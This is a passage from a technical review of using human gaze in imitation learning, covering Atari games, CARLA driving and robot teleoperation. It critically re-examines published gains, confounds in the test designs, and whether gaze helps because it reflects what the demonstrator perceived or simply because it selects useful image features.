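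A newer approach uses gaze before the network chooses an action. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) describes a perception module that turns the scene into symbolic statements about objects and their relations, and gaze guides which statements the module focuses on. One reason for this approach is that the earlier methods all produce a neural policy whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

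### Large early gains

The first results for gaze looked impressive. On the 20 games of Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues reported that AGIL scored 115% more than plain behaviour cloning on average and did better in 19 games. The exception was Enduro, a driving game, where it scored 5.5% less. In the original AGIL experiments, the Enduro score had improved by 23%, so even the direction of the effect in that game wasn't stable.

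The average depends heavily on Breakout, where the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1, an increase of 1,138%. Without Breakout, the average gain is about 61%. Both machines played Breakout very badly compared with the human players, who averaged 440 points. Gaze also may not account for all of the improvement. AGIL's action network receives one frame, which cannot show whether the ball is rising or falling, but its gaze map comes from a network that receives four successive frames. The map may therefore have given the action network information about the ball's direction.

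The same experiments show that matching a player's actions is only loosely related to playing well. In Breakout, AGIL predicted the players' actions only about one percentage point more accurately than plain cloning, yet its relative gain in score was very large. In Space Invaders, it predicted them more than eight points more accurately but scored only 0.45% higher.

Saran and Short used the same dataset. With 15 minutes of play per game, adding CGL to behaviour cloning raised scores by an average of 95.1%, with improvements in 19 of 20 games. With 300 minutes, scores improved in all 20 games, by an average of 86.2%. One game again accounts for much of the 95.1% average. The score in Montezuma's Revenge went from 100 to 1,200, and the average gain over the other 19 games is about 42%. Saran and Short also chose α by trying seven values, while plain cloning has no such parameter to tune.

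One test of AGIL gave its second path the ordinary image instead of the masked one, which kept the larger network but removed the gaze. With 300 minutes of data, this version scored 28.4% above plain cloning, compared with 52.3% for AGIL, so about half of AGIL's advantage could have come from its larger network.

Another check replaced the gaze map with a map of whatever had moved between frames. It used a variant of cloning in which the learner sees the demonstrator's screen but not her key presses, and has to infer her actions. With 300 minutes of data, CGL improved this learner's scores by 344% with gaze and by 213% with motion, but most of the difference comes from Centipede. The motion map, which needs no eye tracker, did about as well as the gaze map in most of these games. Without Centipede, the average improvements are about 101% for gaze and 108% for motion. With 15 minutes of data,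 gaze did slightly better, 121% to 112%.

Saran and Short then tested causal confusion directly. Following de Haan and colleagues, they overlaid the player's previous action on each frame as text. Players often repeat an action for many frames, so a learner can predict the next action from this label but then fail badly when it has to play. With the label added, plain cloning lost an average of 47.8% of its score and cloning with CGL lost 34.0%, so gaze helped but most of the loss remained.

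### The 2025 comparison

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained all of these methods on their own Atari recordings. For each of the 15 games, they trained eight networks per method from different random starting points and played 100 episodes with each. They tuned the settings of every method, including the competing ones. The table shows the average gain over behaviour cloning, with the median game's gain in brackets.

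| Method | How it uses gaze | Ordinary games | Previous action shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra image channel | −11.8% (−6.1%) | −1.4% (−0.3%) |
| Blurring method, by Biswas and colleagues | Compares blurred copies | 1.3% (1.2%) | 0.6% (−0.3%) |
| CGL | Penalizes neglect | 1.4% (0.1%) | 0.8% (−1.3%) |
| AGIL | Masks the input | 3.5% (6.2%) | 8.0% (7.2%) |
| GRIL | Predicts gaze as a second task | 5.2% (1.8%) | 12.8% (8.6%) |
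| GMD | Shapes dropout | 9.6% (7.1%) | 17.9% (15.8%) |
| GABRIL | Matches activations to the mask | 13.0% (8.8%) | 27.1% (21.5%) |
| OREO | None | 13.0% (9.9%) | 11.3% (7.0%) |
| OREO with GABRIL | Matches activations to the mask | 21.9% (16.1%) | 29.3% (25.4%) |
| GMD with GABRIL | Shapes dropout and matches activations | 22.7% (21.2%) | 32.7% (27.0%) |

CGL's gain fell from 95% to 1.4%. A different choice of games does not explain the drop, because on the eleven games that appear in both studies, CGL gained about 70% in Saran and Short's experiments with 300 minutes of data and about 2% here.

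The stronger starting point probably explains some of the difference. In Seaquest, plain cloning scored 506 in the new experiments, against 176 with 300 minutes of data in the older ones. The older scores also look erratic. In Alien, plain cloning scored 1,575 with 15 minutes of data and only 694 with 300, which suggests that luck in training played a large part. But the players, the gaze maps and the pace of the games changed too, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. AGIL, CGL and GABRIL also each did best in experiments that their own inventors ran, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than any of these.

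In the ordinary games, the result that most weakens the case for gaze comes from OREO, a 2021 method that uses none. OREO automatically divides the image into objects and hides all the pixels of randomly chosen objects during training, so the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. Its average gain equals GABRIL's, and its median is slightly higher. On these figures alone, an eye tracker is hard to justify if the only aim is a better score. However, OREO and GABRIL together gained 21.9%, considerably more than either alone, so gaze does seem to add something that random hiding doesn't.

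Gaze has a clearer advantage when the previous action appears on screen. GABRIL gained 27.1% and OREO 11.3%, and GABRIL beat plain cloning in 14 of the 15 games. This is probably because random hiding covers the action label only as often as any other object, while the gaze mask leaves it dark in every frame.

The test favors gaze, though. The labels seem to have been added to the training images after play, so the players could not have looked at them. A real brake light sits next to the speedometer, which drivers check constantly. The gain is also measured against a learner that the label had already made much worse. In Q*bert, the label cut plain cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it to 5,840. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the label on screen still scored below plain cloning without it.

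The abstract of the GABRIL paper gives the method's improvement over behaviour cloning as "around 179% more" than that of other baselines. This percentage compares gains over cloning, not scores. If one method gains 10% over cloning and another gains 5%, the first gain is "100% more" than the second, even though the scores differ by less than 5%. The published averages don't reproduce the 179%. GABRIL's gain is 150% larger than that of GRIL, the best rival in its category, in the ordinary games and 112% larger with the label. Compared with GMD's, it is 35% and 51% larger. GABRIL's 13% gain over cloning is more informative about actual play.

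Recording gaze takes equipment and effort, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tried training with all the demonstrations but only some of the gaze data. In Seaquest and Demon Attack, GABRIL still did reasonably well with 20% of it. They recorded about 77 minutes per game on average, so 20% would be about 15 minutes. Someone with a large archive of demonstrations and no eye-tracking data might therefore need to record only a little gaze. But Seaquest and Demon Attack are also the two games in which GABRIL improved most over plain cloning, and the error bars on the published graphs show only a fifth of the standard deviation.

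### Results in driving

For driving, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained each method on all 200 of their CARLA demonstrations, which come from tasks prone to causal confusion. They then tested the trained networks on 40 routes sampled from those in the demonstrations and on new routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. The driving score, a percentage, combined how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions and other failures.

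GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on the familiar routes and 8.5% on the new ones, more than any other method tested. These are probably percentage points, though the paper does not specify. The blurring method came second, although it had barely helped in the Atari games, so a method's ranking in games is a poor guide to its ranking in driving.

I would be cautious about the size of the driving gain.

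Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method, whereas the Atari comparison used eight per game, so a lucky training run could explain part of the result. They also left out OREO, the only rival that had matched GABRIL in ordinary games, because it trained too slowly.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues illustrate the difference with a left turn at a junction. The GABRIL network's strongest activations covered the oncoming cars and the traffic light ahead, while the plain network's covered traffic lights at the side. This is the kind of change the method should produce, though one scene is weak evidence.

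Biswas and colleagues had less data and a harder setting. Seven people drove in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, where they could turn their heads naturally, and provided about 70 minutes of usable driving. The researchers used the human gaze only to fine-tune Learning by Cheating, a network already trained on more than 350 minutes of automatically generated driving. They report that the fine-tuned network drove better than the original, and that the regions governing its output agreed better with where drivers looked.

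More recent work on driving has started to replace gaze with labels. *FocusDrive* (2026) describes a model that names an important object, locates it in the image and then uses that part of the image to reason towards a driving decision. The model learns to predict recorded driver gaze as one of its tasks, but its training labels for planning come from automatic screening for risky objects, followed by human review. These labels mark what a driver ought to consider, so they could include a cyclist whom a particular driver never saw.

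### Confusion over time

All these methods use gaze to mark places in an image, but changes from one frame to the next can also mislead a learner. A network that receives several recent frames can often infer what the driver was just doing and predict that she will continue. This prediction is usually correct, because braking or turning lasts for many frames. Researchers call this reliance on past actions the copycat problem. Biswas and colleagues describe a network that received the car's recent path as an extra input. It predicted held-out demonstrations better than a network without that input, but drove much worse.

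They also describe a network that learned to stay still. Its training data contained many frames of cars waiting at lights, in which low speed went together with not accelerating, so the network stopped at a red light and stayed there after the light turned green. Gaze data would not necessarily fix this. The driver was looking at the traffic light, but a gaze mask only darkens parts of the image, and speed often reaches the network as a separate number.

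A mask also cannot remove evidence of the previous action from the places the demonstrator looked at. A driver following another car watches the gap between them, and changes in that gap over several frames reveal whether she has been braking. The label in the Atari tests was much easier to deal with because it put the previous action in one fixed part of the screen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL is not designed for confusion over time. Some driving systems rely on a cruder remedy. Transfuser, another network for CARLA, makes the car creep forward if it has not moved for 55 seconds, unless its laser sensor detects something in front.

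## What changes when the demonstrator works through a robot's cameras?

A driver can see things that the car's cameras don't record. Someone operating a robot remotely (teleoperation) may have only the robot's own video to go on. The saved video then contains everything she could see, so nobody has to work out, as with a driver, what a mirror showed or a parked car hid. Outside video games, this is the setting where a sensor record best captures what the demonstrator could see.

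Many robot demonstrations lack this advantage. On ALOHA, a two-armed research system, the operator moves "leader" arms by hand while "follower" arms copy the movement. She normally watches the followers directly from a distance, but the policy receives only camera images. If she can see a handle on the far side of a cup, hidden from the cameras, she will reach around the cup, and the log will contain her reach but no image of the handle.

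Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, describe a version of ALOHA that closes most of this gap. A third arm carries a stereo camera, and the operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows her one camera image per eye. The third arm follows her head, and the headset tracks her gaze. Video takes time to reach the headset, so a gaze reading that arrives with one frame may belong to an earlier one. The system therefore numbers every frame, and the headset returns each gaze reading with the number of the frame it belongs to. (For frames without a reading, software interpolates between neighbours.)

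Some mismatch remains even when the operator sees through the robot's cameras. She could judge depth from two images, but the policy receives only the left camera's image. The policy also receives the robot's exact joint angles, which she could only estimate by eye. But the designers know about these differences and could correct the first by training the policy on both images.

### One view on the screen, three in the policy

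Robot policies often take in several camera views at once, which complicates the use of gaze. For *GazeAct* (2026), Pani, Yuan and colleagues had ALOHA operators work from a screen that showed one view at a time. Operators could switch between the left wrist camera, the right wrist camera and a fixed overhead camera. An eye tracker sampled the operator's gaze 300 times a second, and the software logged each reading with its time, position in the image and the view on display. Twenty people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each.

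The log of active views is unusually good evidence of what an operator could not see. While the overhead view is on screen, the display does not show her a pill visible only to the wrist camera, although she may remember it from before she switched. However, Pani and colleagues do not say whether anything blocked her direct view of the robot. If nothing did, she could glance past the screen and neither log would record it.

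The policy needs a gaze target for all three views, so the method transfers each gaze point to the two views that were not on display. Suppose the demonstrator looks at the button of a rice cooker in the overhead view. The method uses a depth reading to locate the button in space and the camera calibration to calculate where it should appear in each wrist image. It then corrects that estimate by matching visual features within a small search region. On 300 frames that an annotator marked by hand, the correction reduced the average error from 2.57 to 1.36 patches, the small squares into which the policy divides an image.

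Transferring the demonstrator's gaze point to a wrist camera's image fails when the depth reading is missing, the point falls outside that image or the views barely overlap. In five representative tasks, the transfer succeeded for 71.0% of right-wrist targets and 79.4% of left-wrist ones. For the other 29.0% and 20.6%, the method uses the centre of the image as the target, regardless of where she looked. Even a successful transfer marks a point in an image she was not looking at. That point is a reasonable training target, but a learner that treated it as a gaze record would wrongly infer that she had inspected three images when she had seen only one.

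Pani and colleagues used the targets to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Inside the network, attention weights determine how much each image patch contributes. For each view, the training loss is

L = L_action + λ · Σⱼ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

where L_action is the ordinary imitation loss, Gⱼ is the share of gaze on patch j, Sⱼ is the share of the network's attention there, and λ is a weight. The second term has the same form as Saran and Short's penalty for Atari, but it compares gaze with attention weights instead of activations. The robot needs no gaze data once training is over.

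Over 18 real tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Each policy made 100 attempts per task, half of them with objects moved, altered or surrounded by unfamiliar clutter, and the gain was about the same in both halves. Gains on individual tasks ranged from 3 percentage points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. The two policies' 95% confidence intervals overlap on every task except the cup task, but chance variation between attempts is unlikely to have produced gains on all 18. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because Pani and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

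The gain also depends on giving gaze a small weight (λ). In six of the tasks, success averaged 59.5% without gaze, 73.5% with λ at 0.001, 58.0% at 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. The figures for λ = 0.001 are identical to those in the main result, so choosing the best λ may have inflated the results for these six tasks. Their average gain was 14 points, compared with about 9 for the other twelve. In the same six tasks, real gaze also outperformed targets from a saliency model.

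### Equipment that changes where people look

People may look differently when they teleoperate a robot than when they handle objects ordinarily. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* at Toyota and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, with 16 participants, about half of whom had never used a demonstration device. Participants picked up a fork or spoon and placed it in a cup or on a knife rest.

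Eight of them did this in four ways: with their bare hands ("natural"), with a handheld robot gripper (UMI), with an ALOHA leader arm used directly on the objects, and with the full leader-follower system. They always watched the scene with their own eyes. The other eight always used their bare hands, but saw the scene either normally or through a headset showing the view from head height or from above. In each group, half the participants used the devices in the reverse order.

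Ishida and colleagues calculated the gaze point's average distance in the image from the goal (the utensil when picking, its destination when placing) and from the hand or gripper. The goal-to-control gaze ratio is the share of episodes in which the gaze was closer, on average, to the goal. The ratio is coarse because a narrow difference counts as much as a wide one. During placing, a look at the utensil in the gripper also counts as a look at the gripper, because the annotators marked the gripper at the point where it held the utensil.

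The leader-follower system gave a significantly lower ratio than each of the other three methods during picking, and a lower ratio than bare hands or the leader arm during placing. Ishida and colleagues think this is because people can feel where their own hands are but have to watch a robot's. Participants' workload ratings also differed between every pair of devices. In the headset group, participants looked at the hand more with the view from above than with the view from head height, but neither view differed significantly from normal sight in the reported comparisons. Telling participants to look at the objects raised the ratio in both groups.

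A headset or screen can make the sensor record more complete, but it can also change the operator's gaze behaviour. For example, an operator who keeps looking at the gripper may only be checking that it went where she sent it.

Ishida and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a trained robot. They trained a separate gaze predictor on the data from each device in the first group and applied all four predictors to the same set of leader-follower robot demonstrations, so only the source of the gaze changed between conditions. While training the policy, they kept the part of each image near the predicted gaze point and increasingly blended the rest with a fractal pattern. The table shows how many of 16 attempts succeeded at each stage of putting the fork in the cup.

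| Source of gaze | Pick, familiar scene | Place, familiar scene | Pick, added clutter | Place, added clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Natural | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| UMI gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Leader arm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader-follower | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the familiar scene, natural gaze raised picking from 7 successes in 16 attempts to 12, and leader-follower gaze cut it to none. The evidence for the fall is much stronger than the evidence for the rise. Fisher's exact test gives two equally good policies about a 15% chance of differing by as much as 7 against 12, but less than a 1% chance of differing by as much as 7 against 0. The benefit of natural gaze is clearer in clutter, where picking rose from 3 successes to 11.

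The gaze ratio doesn't explain every result. During picking, it did not differ significantly between the leader arm and bare hands, yet the leader-arm policy succeeded half as often as the natural one. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looks at the gripper add little because joint positions are already available to the robot, and that gaze divided between several things is harder to predict. They trained no policies on headset gaze, so this experiment doesn't show whether it would help or hurt.

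The gaze in *GazeAct* also came from ALOHA operators, and it helped. The screen may have contributed, because a wrist camera shows the gripper and the object close together, but a more likely reason is how strongly each method enforces the gaze. If a predictor trained on leader-follower gaze points to the gripper, blending out the rest of the image can obscure the fork. A loss with a weight of 0.001 shifts the network's attention only slightly. When Pani and colleagues raised that weight to 10, their policy also did worse than one without gaze.

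Natural gaze, from people using their bare hands, produced the best policy. Leader-follower gaze was the worst source for training, even though it came from people using the system used for the robot demonstrations and is better evidence of what an operator of that system looks at.

### Robots that learn where to look

A headset that controls the robot's camera gives the learner another kind of record. The camera turns with the operator's head, so the log shows which part of the scene she chose to inspect, much as camera moves do in StarCraft. She cannot have seen a part of the scene before the camera turned to it.

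Nakagawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Active Neck Motion Enabling Robot Manipulation*, trained a robot to copy the operator's head movements as well as her arm movements. Because the robot's camera lags slightly behind her head, the headset shows the video on a virtual surface that turns with the camera, not with her head, to prevent nausea. If she turns quickly, the old picture stays off to one side of her view until the camera catches up.

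The trained system predicts the next camera movement and the gaze point from the whole image, then predicts the arm movement from a crop around that point. Nakagawa and colleagues compared it with a fixed-camera version at picking up an imitation apple. When the apple was in view, the moving camera succeeded in 143 of 152 attempts and the fixed one in 132. When the apple was at the edge of the fixed camera's view or outside it, the moving camera succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts and the fixed one in 3. A fixed camera can hardly guide an arm to an apple outside its view, and its training data left out cases where the apple was completely out of view. The in-view result is more informative because it suggests that a constantly changing viewpoint did not interfere with learning.

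Chuang and colleagues use gaze to reduce computation. Their policy imitates the fovea, with small patches around the predicted gaze point and larger ones further out. It uses 20 patches instead of the 324 in a uniform fine grid, which cuts the image encoder's computation by 94%. A coarse uniform grid of 20 patches saves nearly as much, so the value of gaze depends on whether it puts the patches in the right places.

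Using gaze mostly helped in simulation. Averaged over six tasks, with all the image encoders pretrained the same way, the better gaze-based policy succeeded in 74% of attempts, the fine grid in 70% and the coarse grid in 66%. With distracting objects nearby, the averages fell to 51%, 45% and 36%. On a real robot, with 50 attempts per condition, the gaze-based policy did slightly worse than the fine grid at putting a ball through a toy hoop (62% against 64%) and at inserting a toothbrush into a hole (18% against 24%). With distractors, it did better with the ball and worse with the toothbrush. One operator gave all the demonstrations for each task, so the policies may also have learned that person's gaze habits.

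A second version, which predicts its next gaze point along with its actions, often failed to hang a package on a small hook. It had to move its gaze from the package to the hook, but the coarse outer patches barely showed the hook, so the policy had too little of the peripheral vision that people use to guide their next look.

These policies use a prediction of where a person would look. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person instead looks at the target while the robot works. She wears eye-tracking glasses, looks at one of several similar cups and says a keyword. Software outlines the cup in the glasses' image, finds the best match in the robot's camera image and marks it there for the policy. Over 15 tasks with 50 attempts each, the robot succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the best alternative method, which had to find the target from a detailed verbal description.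 When the person changed her mind in the middle of a movement, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 and 5 for two other methods.

Much of this advantage comes from giving the robot information that is hard to put into words. The person giving an order uses their gaze to point. The robot demonstrations were recorded without eye tracking, and annotators marked the targets afterwards. The keyword matters because people also look at things they do not want. Zuo and colleagues list these exploratory looks among the limitations of their system. A gaze log from a demonstration also contains them, but it has no keyword to separate them from the rest.

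### Hiding things from the demonstrator

A camera feed also lets researchers hide things from the demonstrator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people use a robot arm to insert pegs of different shapes into matching holes, guided by two wrist cameras. In one condition, software masked the hole in the live video. The operator knew the hole's approximate location but not its orientation, and each attempt began with the peg at a random angle. The saved recordings contained the unmasked images.

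An operator who can see the hole turns the peg to the right angle and pushes it in. A network copying her has to read the correct angle from the image, and if it trains on only two shapes, it may learn something that works only for those two. A blindfolded operator, who cannot see the hole, tries one angle after another until the peg drops in, and this works for almost any shape. Zisselman and colleagues therefore expected the blindfolded demonstrations to transfer better to new shapes.

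The researchers trained policies on a square and a star, and tested them on those two shapes as well as a plus sign and an ellipse. They also tried adding random noise to the operator's video instead of masking the hole.

| Operator's view | Operator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
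| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Masking the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one attempt in five to nearly all. It also helped with the square and the star, perhaps because searching for the angle compensates for small errors in lighting and control. Heavy noise often made the operators fail, and the policies trained on their demonstrations did badly on most shapes.

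The same idea worked in two maze games. Players who saw only their immediate surroundings took 51.6 steps on average to finish a maze, compared with 28.6 for players who saw all of it. Policies trained on either group did about equally well on the training mazes, but those trained on the restricted players did better on new ones. Because longer demonstrations contain more data, Zisselman and colleagues also trained a policy on enough extra full-view games to match the total number of steps, but it still did worse on new mazes.

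They also derived an upper limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible reward, averaged over tasks. The limit contains the term

√( I · |A| · log(|A| / δ) / m )

where I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal representation of it (roughly, how much her mind holds about which task she faces), |A| is the number of available actions, m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and δ sets how confident the guarantee is. Halving I shrinks this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator choose worse actions, which fits the results with heavy noise. The proof assumes a finite list of actions, so it covers the mazes but not the continuous movements of the robot arm. The experiments also change I without measuring it, since they record how widely people explored and not what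 they knew.

These recordings would mislead a learner trying to infer the reward. In the maze game, the player is a mouse looking for cheese, and the saved images show the cheese in plain view while the mouse walks down a dead end. An IRL algorithm would infer that the player didn't much want the cheese or was bad at the game. This is the same error as blaming the driver for ignoring feet that only the roof sensor detected, and here researchers could prevent it by also saving the masked images the player saw. Zisselman and colleagues tested only the policies, but their set-up would suit a test of reward recovery because the experimenter knows what the player wanted and controls what she could see.

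## Do these gains show what the demonstrator perceived?

One possible explanation for the gains, the perception explanation, is that gaze gives the learner evidence of what the demonstrator knew. If the driver looked beneath the parked van and then braked, her gaze suggests that she braked because she saw the pedestrian's feet. If she drove on without looking there, she may not have seen them, so the learner shouldn't conclude that she is indifferent to pedestrians.

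The feature-selection explanation is that gaze could also help without telling the learner anything specific to the demonstrator. A network has to learn from limited examples which parts of an image matter, and a map of the useful parts makes this easier, whoever drew it. Any competent viewer could mark the traffic light, the oncoming cars and the gap beneath the van.

The two explanations predict different results when researchers replace the demonstrator's gaze with a map from another source. If the perception explanation is right, the replacement should lose much of the gain, especially in episodes where she saw something others would miss or missed something others would see. If feature selection explains the whole gain, a replacement that marks the useful regions equally well should work equally well, and a cleaner one should work better. An early result pointed toward feature selection.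 In Seaquest, AGIL's map of where a player would probably look improved predictions of her actions more than a blur based on where she really looked, although Zhang and colleagues applied the map and the blur differently.

### Replacing the operator's gaze

Pani and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using six of the robot tasks in *GazeAct*. They trained the network's attention to match different targets: the operators' real gaze, the output of an existing network that predicts where people look in head-worn camera video, a uniform target that weights every image patch equally, and a central target that favours the middle of the image. The table shows success rates in per cent.

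| Task | No gaze | Uniform | Central | Predicted gaze | Real gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup onto plate | 39 | 36 | 43 | 58 | 64 |
| Cup into container | 66 | 57 | 59 | 69 | 73 |
| Towel into basket | 78 | 62 | 73 | 80 | 90 |
| Cube onto plate | 73 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 82 |
| Syringe onto tray | 46 | 38 | 44 | 56 | 61 |
| Open rice cooker | 55 | 47 | 51 | 63 | 71 |
| Average | 59.5 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 67.2 | 73.5 |

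The uniform and central targets did worse on average than no target, so the benefit depends on which target guides the network's attention. Predicted gaze helped on all six tasks and produced a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 14 for real gaze. The prediction network had no access to the operators' eyes, so it cannot have given the policy information about what a particular operator saw.

Its share of the gain ranged from 19 of 25 points for putting the cup on the plate to 2 of 12 for the towel. Luck in the attempts probably doesn't explain the remaining 6.3 points. If every policy made 100 attempts per task, as in the main experiment, there would be less than a 2% chance of two equally good policies differing by that much. Luck in training could still explain the difference.

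The weight on the gaze term had a larger effect than the choice between real and predicted gaze, since even real gaze did worse than none at a weight of 0.01. Pani and colleagues don't report tuning the weight separately for each substitute, so the substitutes may have been at a disadvantage. This is somewhat less of a concern for predicted gaze, because the earlier *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used the same prediction network in simulation, tried the same three weights, and also got its best results with 0.001.

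That earlier paper used no recorded gaze in training. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which a robot picks up an object from one of ten locations, predicted gaze raised the success rate from 85.9% to 95.5%, averaged over three training runs. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, the average rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. To check the predictions, Pani and Yang recorded the eyes of people watching videos of the tasks. Based on the overlap they report, about 26 of the 32 regions these viewers looked at most were also among the 32 the network ranked highest. A model can therefore predict much of where a typical viewer looks, which is useful for training a robot, but it does not capture how a particular operator's gaze differed.

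*GazeAct* includes another test on LIBERO-Spatial, using real gaze from spectators instead of the demonstrators. Participants watched the demonstrations on a screen while an eye tracker recorded them, and the policy trained on their gaze. Success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%, with gains at all ten locations. The increase of 11.7 points is close to the 10.5 points that operators' own gaze produced over the 18 real tasks, but the robots, tasks and starting success rates differ, so the results do not show that spectators' gaze is as good as operators'. The increase also cannot be compared with the 9.6 points from predicted gaze, because the policy in that test started at 85.9% and had much less room to improve. Still, a learner can clearly gain a lot from spectators' gaze, as researchers who pool the gaze of laboratory viewers for driving had hoped.

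The experiment by Ishida and colleagues fits the same pattern. Their robot benefited most from the gaze of people using their bare hands. Gaze from people using the leader-follower system did the most harm, even though the robot demonstrations were recorded with that system. If gaze helped by revealing what an operator of that system saw, the leader-follower gaze should have helped more.

### A map from a vision-language model

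*AutoFocus-IL* (2025), by Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, uses a four-step method in which a vision-language model, rather than a human viewer, identifies what matters in each demonstration. The model takes images and text as input and produces text.

1. The model receives 25 frames from a demonstration and writes a summary of the task, the surroundings and the risks, along with a list of objects that might appear.
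2. An object detector finds those objects in every frame, and software tracks them from one frame to the next. The software starts a new segment whenever an object appears or disappears.
3. For the first frame of each segment, the model receives the image, the summary, the list of visible objects and the demonstrator's action. It picks the objects that were important for deciding on that action, and the method drops the others for the rest of the segment.
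4. Software places a blurred spot on each chosen object, using its position in the current frame and the four before it. Older spots are fainter and wider.

The resulting map resembles a gaze mask, except that it contains nothing from the future. During training, the loss is

L = L_BC + λ · ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²(o)‖

where g is the map, ψ(o) is the network's last layer of activations for image o, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. Activation costs nothing where the map is bright and a lot where it is dark.

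Gong and colleagues tested the method on the CARLA driving demonstrations that came with GABRIL. It did not use the recorded gaze, but the competing methods did. All four GABRIL authors also worked on *AutoFocus-IL*, so they had no obvious reason to understate the value of gaze. In half the tests, icons at the top of the image showed the previous action, to provoke causal confusion. The table gives driving scores in per cent.

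| Method | Familiar routes | New routes | Familiar routes with icons | New routes with icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.8 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GRIL | 50.1 | 21.9 | 44.3 | 16.6 |
| AGIL | 53.9 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 21.9 |
| GABRIL | 55.2 | 19.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | 49.8 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.4 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL scored highest in every column. Its lead over plain cloning is large, but its lead over the best gaze method may be due to chance. The paper's text reports that lead as more than 2.2 points on familiar routes and 1.7 on new ones, while the scores in its chart give 7.1 and 1.5. The standard errors for AutoFocus-IL are 3.9 and 2.8 points, and each score comes from only 20 drives. The model's map seems to have worked about as well as human gaze or somewhat better.

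GABRIL and AutoFocus-IL differ in their loss as well as in the source of their maps. GABRIL requires activations to match the mask everywhere, whereas AutoFocus-IL only penalizes activation outside its map. Details of how the map is made also matter. When AutoFocus-IL's vision-language model was given only the current frame, with the same loss, the average score fell from 41.0% to 28.3%, not far above plain cloning's 25.4%. GABRIL averaged 33.9%, so whether human gaze appears better than the model depends on whether the model is given earlier frames.

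The model is also given the driver's action when it selects the objects. If she brakes and there are feet under the van, it will probably select the feet, even if she never saw them and braked because she always slows down near vans. If she brakes because of a horn, it can still only select something visible. Its map is a plausible explanation composed after the event. The map improved the policy's driving, but it adds no independent evidence of what she perceived.

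Some methods don't need a viewer. *ActGaze* (2026) trains a robot policy to predict where to look by altering the image and measuring how this changes the policy's actions. Without this signal, the predicted gaze spread almost evenly over the image. When the researchers trained everything together from the start, the gaze kept drifting because the policy could not yet predict actions reliably enough to show which alterations mattered. In this method, "gaze" means the regions on which good actions depend, so any benefit has to come from feature selection.

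### What GABRIL's proof covers

A mathematical argument motivates GABRIL, and it might seem to tie the method to the demonstrator's mind. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide everything that shapes an image into causal factors S, which an optimal agent needs for its decision, and confounding variables T, which may go together with the right action but do not determine it. For a driver at a junction, S includes the traffic light and T includes the brake indicator on the dashboard. They call a policy π robust if changing only the confounders leaves its actions alone:

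P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

The "do" means somebody sets the variables to these values, as in an experiment, instead of waiting for them to occur. A robust policy should not brake just because somebody switched the dashboard indicator on by hand.

The proof needs two conditions. One is that gaze g does not respond to confounders:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

The other concerns the structure of the network. As in GABRIL's loss, an encoder ψ produces the activations and a gaze predictor φ computes a mask from them, so g = φ(ψ(o)). A function f turns the same activations into an action, so π(o) = f(ψ(o)). The proof requires φ to be invertible, which means that the activations can be worked out exactly from the mask. It then takes two lines:

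π(o) = f(ψ(o)) = f(φ⁻¹(g))

P(f(φ⁻¹(g)) | do(s, t)) = P(f(φ⁻¹(g)) | do(s, t′))

The first line means that the action depends on the image only through the gaze mask. The confounders don't affect the mask, so they cannot affect anything computed from it, which gives the second line.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why neither condition holds in practice. Confounders can distract even an expert, so gaze does respond to them. With an invertible predictor, the policy would be robust but would drive badly, because the mask records where the expert looked but not what was there. If she looks at a traffic light in the same way when it is red and when it is green, the two masks are identical, and a policy that depends only on the mask must act the same way both times. So the encoder has to keep information that the mask lacks, such as the colour of the light, and then the mask no longer determines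 the activations. The predictor they use also discards information by design, because it averages over filters. The proposition therefore inspired the loss function but does not guarantee anything about the trained network.

Even if both conditions held, the conclusion would be about robustness. The argument has no variable for the demonstrator's belief or for anything she perceived that the camera missed. S contains what an optimal agent needs, so it includes the feet under the van whether or not she noticed them.

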